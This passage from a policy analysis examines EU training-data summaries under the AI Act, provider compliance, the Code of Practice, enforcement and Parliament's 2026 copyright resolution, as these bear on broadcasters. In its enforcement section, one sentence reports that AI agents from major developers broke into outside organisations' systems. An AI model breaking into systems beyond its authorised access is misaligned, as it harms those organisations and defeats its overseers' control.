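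The critics' description leaves out that providers must name large public datasets and link to them where they can. One such dataset is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages published in dated snapshots. If a provider names the snapshot, a broadcaster can look up which of its pages are in it, which is more precise than a list of domains. Finding a page there doesn't prove that a model was trained on it, because providers filter these archives before using them.

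The objection is therefore strong for individual works on other people's websites and weaker for a broadcaster's own pages. "Actively prevents" exaggerates in both cases, because a summary with little detail does not remove an owner's existing legal remedies.

### Trade secrets and the rival templates

In the AI Office's consultation, providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses or the exact composition of their training data. They argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or help competitors. Rights holders and campaign groups wanted a work-by-work list. The Commission settled on different levels of detail for different sources, with the most for public datasets, and doesn't require providers to disclose the exact composition of their data.

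Bensamoun and colleagues think that trade secrecy protects less than the providers claim. Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be something its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. They compare training to cooking, where the ingredients can be public but the recipe stays private. In their comparison, filtering methods are part of the recipe, and the web addresses a company collected data from are ingredients. The AI Office used the same comparison in January 2025 but limited the disclosure of web addresses to domain names.

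The French proposal would make providers list the address of every page they collected, with the date, unless the content was free to use. The task force considers even a list of billions of lines manageable. Since the list would describe the material before filtering, it would reveal little about how a provider selects its data. It would also include pages that the provider later discarded, and the provider would have to show that it had not trained on them. A complete list might still show competitors where to look for data, so the secrecy argument has some force against the French proposal, but very little in the case of Common Crawl, which anyone can download.

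Bensamoun and colleagues accept that the names of licensing partners can stay secret. But under their template, providers would state which sector a licence covers and whether the partner is a public body, which might reveal some deals with public broadcasters.

The digital policy group Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation proposed something between the French list and the Template. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), their blueprint required exact dataset sizes and a weighted list of the top 5 per cent or 100,000 domains for each modality. For a large crawl, the list would name fewer websites than the Template does but show how much each one contributed.

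Open Future mainly objects to the wording of the domain rule. The Template asks for the top 10 per cent "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which a provider could read as permission to publish a single combined list. The Template also does not specify how to compare text with video. If a provider ranks websites by file size, those with a lot of video will rank highest, but a different measure could favour text and leave important video sources off the list.

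### A national broadcaster and a regional one

Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives figures for FineWeb, a public dataset of web text from 4 million domains. The top 1,000 domains account for 13 per cent of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28 per cent. The rest come from millions of smaller websites.

Suppose a provider's own crawl has the same distribution, and that a national public broadcaster's website ranks 3,000th in it by amount of content and a small regional broadcaster's ranks 900,000th.

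| Rule | Domains named | National broadcaster | Regional broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, large provider | 400,000 | Named | Not named |
| Template, small or medium-sized provider | 1,000 | Not named | Not named |
| Open Future and Mozilla | 100,000 or 200,000 | Named, with its weight | Not named |
| Bensamoun and colleagues | All, page by page | Each collected page, with the date | Each collected page, with the date |

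A large provider would leave 3.6 million domains off its list. A smaller provider has to name only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so its list would omit even the national broadcaster.

If the summary names the national broadcaster, the broadcaster learns that the provider trained on something from its website, but not which reports, how many, or when the crawler copied them. The Template requires only the dates of the crawl as a whole, so if the broadcaster opted out during that period, it can't tell whether the copying happened before or after it did so. A single entry such as "example.com" may also cover news, sport and children's programmes.

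The regional broadcaster can't tell whether the provider skipped its website or used it and left it off the list. It can ask, but the provider doesn't have to answer. Neither broadcaster would learn anything about copies of its programmes on other websites.

Suppose the regional broadcaster ranks 1,500th among 20,000 websites from which the provider took video. The January outline would have required the provider to name the top 2,000 video sources, including this one. Under the final Template, whether the broadcaster must be named depends on how the provider combines the modalities.

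If the provider used FineWeb itself instead of running its own crawl, it would name the dataset and wouldn't have to list any domains, because FineWeb is public. Both broadcasters could then search FineWeb for their own pages, and the regional one would be better off than under the domain rule.

### What providers have published

For months after the duty took effect, the largest developers published no summaries using the Template. Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were not meeting even the Template's reduced standard, and quotes the general description of training data in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 and assessed them against 242 criteria for transparency and usefulness. In *How Big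 AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got top marks.

More summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

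OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, shows what a broadcaster gets in practice. The model is in the top size band for text, images, audio and video. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to respect robots.txt. OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply website owners' instructions for GPTBot to the public web datasets it uses, where those instructions are available. This is useful to broadcasters because the final Code has no specific check on datasets that someone else collected.

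The rest is much less informative. OpenAI names Common Crawl but not the snapshots it used, so a broadcaster can't look up its pages. When asked whether it has commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so at least some of the early material probably came from someone else's crawl.

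OpenAI lists kinds of websites in the field for domain names, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but does not name any specific sites. The summary does not mention news, although the Template gives press publications, radio shows and television programmes as examples of content to mention. The summary therefore does not address the EBU's 2023 complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed training data.

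OpenAI's answer seems to fall short because the Template calls for a list of domain names and gives "example.com" as a model, though OpenAI could point out that the explanatory notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". The decision belongs to the AI Office, which sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

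Other providers left similar gaps. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reports that none of the providers had named the specific websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving a version. Mistral did not identify its crawler, which makes the crawler harder for websites to block. Google used one document for a family of models. The researchers also had trouble finding many of the summaries.

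Gahntz works at Mozilla and helped write its rival template, so the research team is not neutral about what a summary should contain. But anyone can check whether a summary names websites. The Template already requires these names, so the providers are at fault for omitting them. The coalitions criticised the Template before any of the large providers had filled it in, and the early results are worse than its wording suggests.

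By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker and graded 64 of them. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one. This count is preliminary, and some of those models may not need a separate summary, because the Commission lets one summary cover several models if the content is identical.

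The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models, including the French company Pleias, which got an A+ in both categories for two of its models. This makes it hard to argue that the Template is too much work for a company the size of Google. The grades are weaker evidence about trade secrets, because developers who already work openly have less to lose by describing their data.

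## The Commission's approval and enforcement of the Code

### The adequacy test

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether a code of practice covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish their view of its adequacy. Article 55 contains extra safety duties for the most advanced models, so the copyright assessment depends on whether the Code covers the duty in Article 53 to have a copyright policy. Whether rights holders find the Code useful, which was the subject of most of the coalitions' complaints, is not part of the assessment.

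The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission concluded in the opinion that the Code met the requirements of both articles. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the AI Board also judged the Code adequate, and that the Commission pointed to twelve commitments across the chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

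Kroet noted in January 2025 that the Commission could approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the Code general validity across the EU. In August the Commission issued only the opinion, and the Code remained voluntary.

On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. The Act also requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But providers get the formal presumption of conformity only by complying with European standards, which do not exist yet.

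None of this protects a signatory from a copyright claim. The AI Office has said it will not decide individual copyright disputes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. National courts still decide them, and the rights holder must prove both that the work was used and that the use infringed copyright.

### Complaints about the process

The March 2025 signatories declared that no Code would be better than the third draft. Even without a Code, Article 53 would still have required providers to have a copyright policy. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself and make them binding. Rights holders might have preferred that outcome, although nothing obliged the Commission to act or to write stricter rules than the experts had.

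The Commission replied that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it. Meyer (2025), in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, points out that the Commission had given the same answer earlier that week to lawmakers worried about the safety section, so the reply had little to do with copyright. Officials had been more specific in January, when they told Kroet that the rules must be abstract because they apply to many sectors, from music to text. That explains why the Code does not name particular technologies for each sector, but not why it requires only "reasonable efforts", since a strict duty can be just as abstract as a lenient one.

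CEPIC's *EU AI Act* reproduces a later letter from the coalition to the member states' ambassadors. The 37 organisations that sent it, which did not include the EBU, suggested temporarily removing the copyright section so that the rest of the Code could go ahead on time. They also asked for a separate consultation on the actual draft of the Template. They accepted that the Code would not change copyright law, but feared that AI companies would cite it in court as a guide to what the law requires.

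That fear is reasonable, though the Commission kept the copyright chapter in the Code. A judge deciding whether a developer took adequate care over opt-outs may well consider a text that the Commission has called adequate. The Code states that it does not affect copyright law, which makes it harder for a developer to rely on the Code in court but does not rule it out.

The charge that the drafters ignored rights holders' comments is harder to support. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a process in which all plenary members could join the relevant working group discussions and send written comments until 30 March. However, model providers also had their own workshops. The chairs planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry (companies that build on other firms' models), but the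 announcement mentions none specifically for rights holders. Rights holders therefore had some grounds for thinking that the AI companies had better access.

The coalitions lost several important arguments, but the changes to the final text on opt-out protocols and complaints also suggest that the drafters listened to some of the criticism.

### Who signed

On the day of the approval, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The Commission's page does not explain why the number is lower, and the difference alone does not show that companies withdrew in protest.

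Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission says xAI must therefore show that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations by "alternative adequate means". Meta announced before the approval that it would not sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

These companies must still comply with Article 53, but a broadcaster can't hold Meta to the Code's complaints procedure. Signing the Code seems to make little difference to the public summary, since Meta's usefulness grades match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap with Chinese developers is larger. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax.

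A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to ensure that they apply the Code consistently. In March 2026 they met to discuss infringing outputs and complaints. Both subjects need clarifying, because the Code does not say which safeguards against infringing outputs are "appropriate" or set a deadline for answering complaints. If signatories settle these points in their own favour, the improvements in the final text will be worth less than they appear.

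### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' obligations applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to meet its obligations. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it false or incomplete information.

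The rules become enforceable a year later for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 than for newer models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems but left this timetable unchanged.

In late August, the AI Office formally asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

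This quick action contradicts any suggestion that the copyright duties would go unenforced. But the Commission was pursuing companies that had supplied nothing, whereas most of the coalitions' complaints about the Template concern companies that supply too little. By Virkkunen's description, a provider that had published a vague summary and replied to the AI Office's emails could have escaped this round.

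The Commission has also questioned the largest developers, but about other matters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but did not mention copyright.

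There was no public report of a fine under these rules by early December 2026, and the Commission was still drafting the procedure for fines in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sets a five-year time limit for fines, which any of six investigative steps would restart, up to a maximum of ten years. That would give the AI Office time for long investigations, but it may have few people to carry them out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, and safety incidents are likely to take much of their attention.

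Rights holders can report problems to the AI Office themselves. Mätzler notes that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that any person or organisation can use the complaint tool. A broadcaster could use it to report a summary that names no websites. An EBU member that builds AI tools on another company's model may also qualify as a downstream provider, and could then complain about that company's copyright policy.

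Four months of enforcement are too few to show whether the Code's commitments are weak in practice. The AI Office has not publicly found any signatory in breach of the copyright chapter, nor has it published evidence that signatories follow it. A real test would be a decision on a signatory that published a summary without naming the websites it crawled.

### Parliament's resolution of March 2026

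The European Parliament had asked for much more by then. On 10 March 2026 it adopted the non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution includes many of the coalitions' demands.

| Subject | Current position | What Parliament wants |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General descriptions and partial lists of sources | An itemised list of all copyright-protected content |
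| Proof of use | The rights holder must prove it | A presumption of use if the provider has not been fully transparent, which the provider can rebut |
| Opt-outs | robots.txt and other recognised protocols | A central list, which the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) would manage |
| Live retrieval by chatbots | Outside the public summary | Express consent, identifiable crawlers and detailed crawling records |
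| Payment | No right to payment in the AI Act | Fair remuneration through licensing, and a study of payment for past uses |

The demand for an itemised list is less firm than it looks, because it appears in a recital and the numbered paragraph on transparency is milder. The recital also states that information about the content used is not a trade secret. The numbered paragraph calls for documentation that goes to a trusted intermediary such as the EUIPO, further work on the Template, and a balance with trade secrets. An intermediary could be a sensible compromise, because it could tell a novelist that a company had used her book but keep the full list from competitors.

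The presumption of use would probably help rights holders most. For the reposted documentary, the broadcaster would no longer have to find evidence inside the provider's datasets. The provider would have to show that it had not used the film, or argue that the text and data mining exception covered the copying. A provider that lost would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs, which would make a vague summary expensive. However, owners could bring claims over works a company had never copied, and it is difficult to prove that a work is absent from an enormous dataset without good records.

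Parliament wants voluntary licences, including collective ones, and opposes letting AI companies buy a global training licence for a flat fee. It also asks the Commission to consider compensating news outlets, especially local and regional ones, that demonstrably lose traffic and revenue to AI systems. Collective licensing could partly answer Bruegel's objection about transaction costs, since a local station would not have to negotiate alone.

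Parliament views the Code fairly favourably. It welcomes the "direction of travel" of the copyright chapter while noting shortcomings, and calls for regular revisions, public copyright policies and a complaints procedure with time limits. It also praises commitments on dataset documentation, although the drafters had deleted the copyright chapter's check on third-party datasets. It may have meant the documentation form in the transparency chapter.

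CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said the proposals would create legal uncertainty and amount to a "compliance tax". Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* quotes CCIA Europe's AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, as saying the EU should enforce the rules it already has. The association also argued that mandatory prior authorisation would hurt start-ups that can't afford long negotiations.

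The warning about start-ups is serious, but it only partly applies to what Parliament proposed. For training on news content, the resolution still relies on a working way to opt out. It demands express consent for uses beyond training, such as chatbots that retrieve current articles. De Champris's call for enforcement is also a limited alternative, because existing enforcement depends on information that companies have been slow to publish.

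The most useful passage for public broadcasters may be the suggestion that the Commission explore extending related rights for news broadcasters to retrieval and other uses beyond training. This could fill a gap that the press publishers' right leaves for television news. Parliament's demand for consent also resembles the first of the EBU's 2025 principles. However, the EBU does not appear to have published a response to the resolution, the approval of the Code or the August information requests, so the resemblance is not evidence that it endorsed Parliament's text.

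The Commission has not yet proposed legislation in response. Its written follow-up mentioned the study of an opt-out registry. In September the Commission opened the consultation on copyright, which also covers live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. The Brussels Times gives the deadline as 3 November 2026, the day Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company*. Many respondents will therefore have described the law on AI training without having read his opinion.
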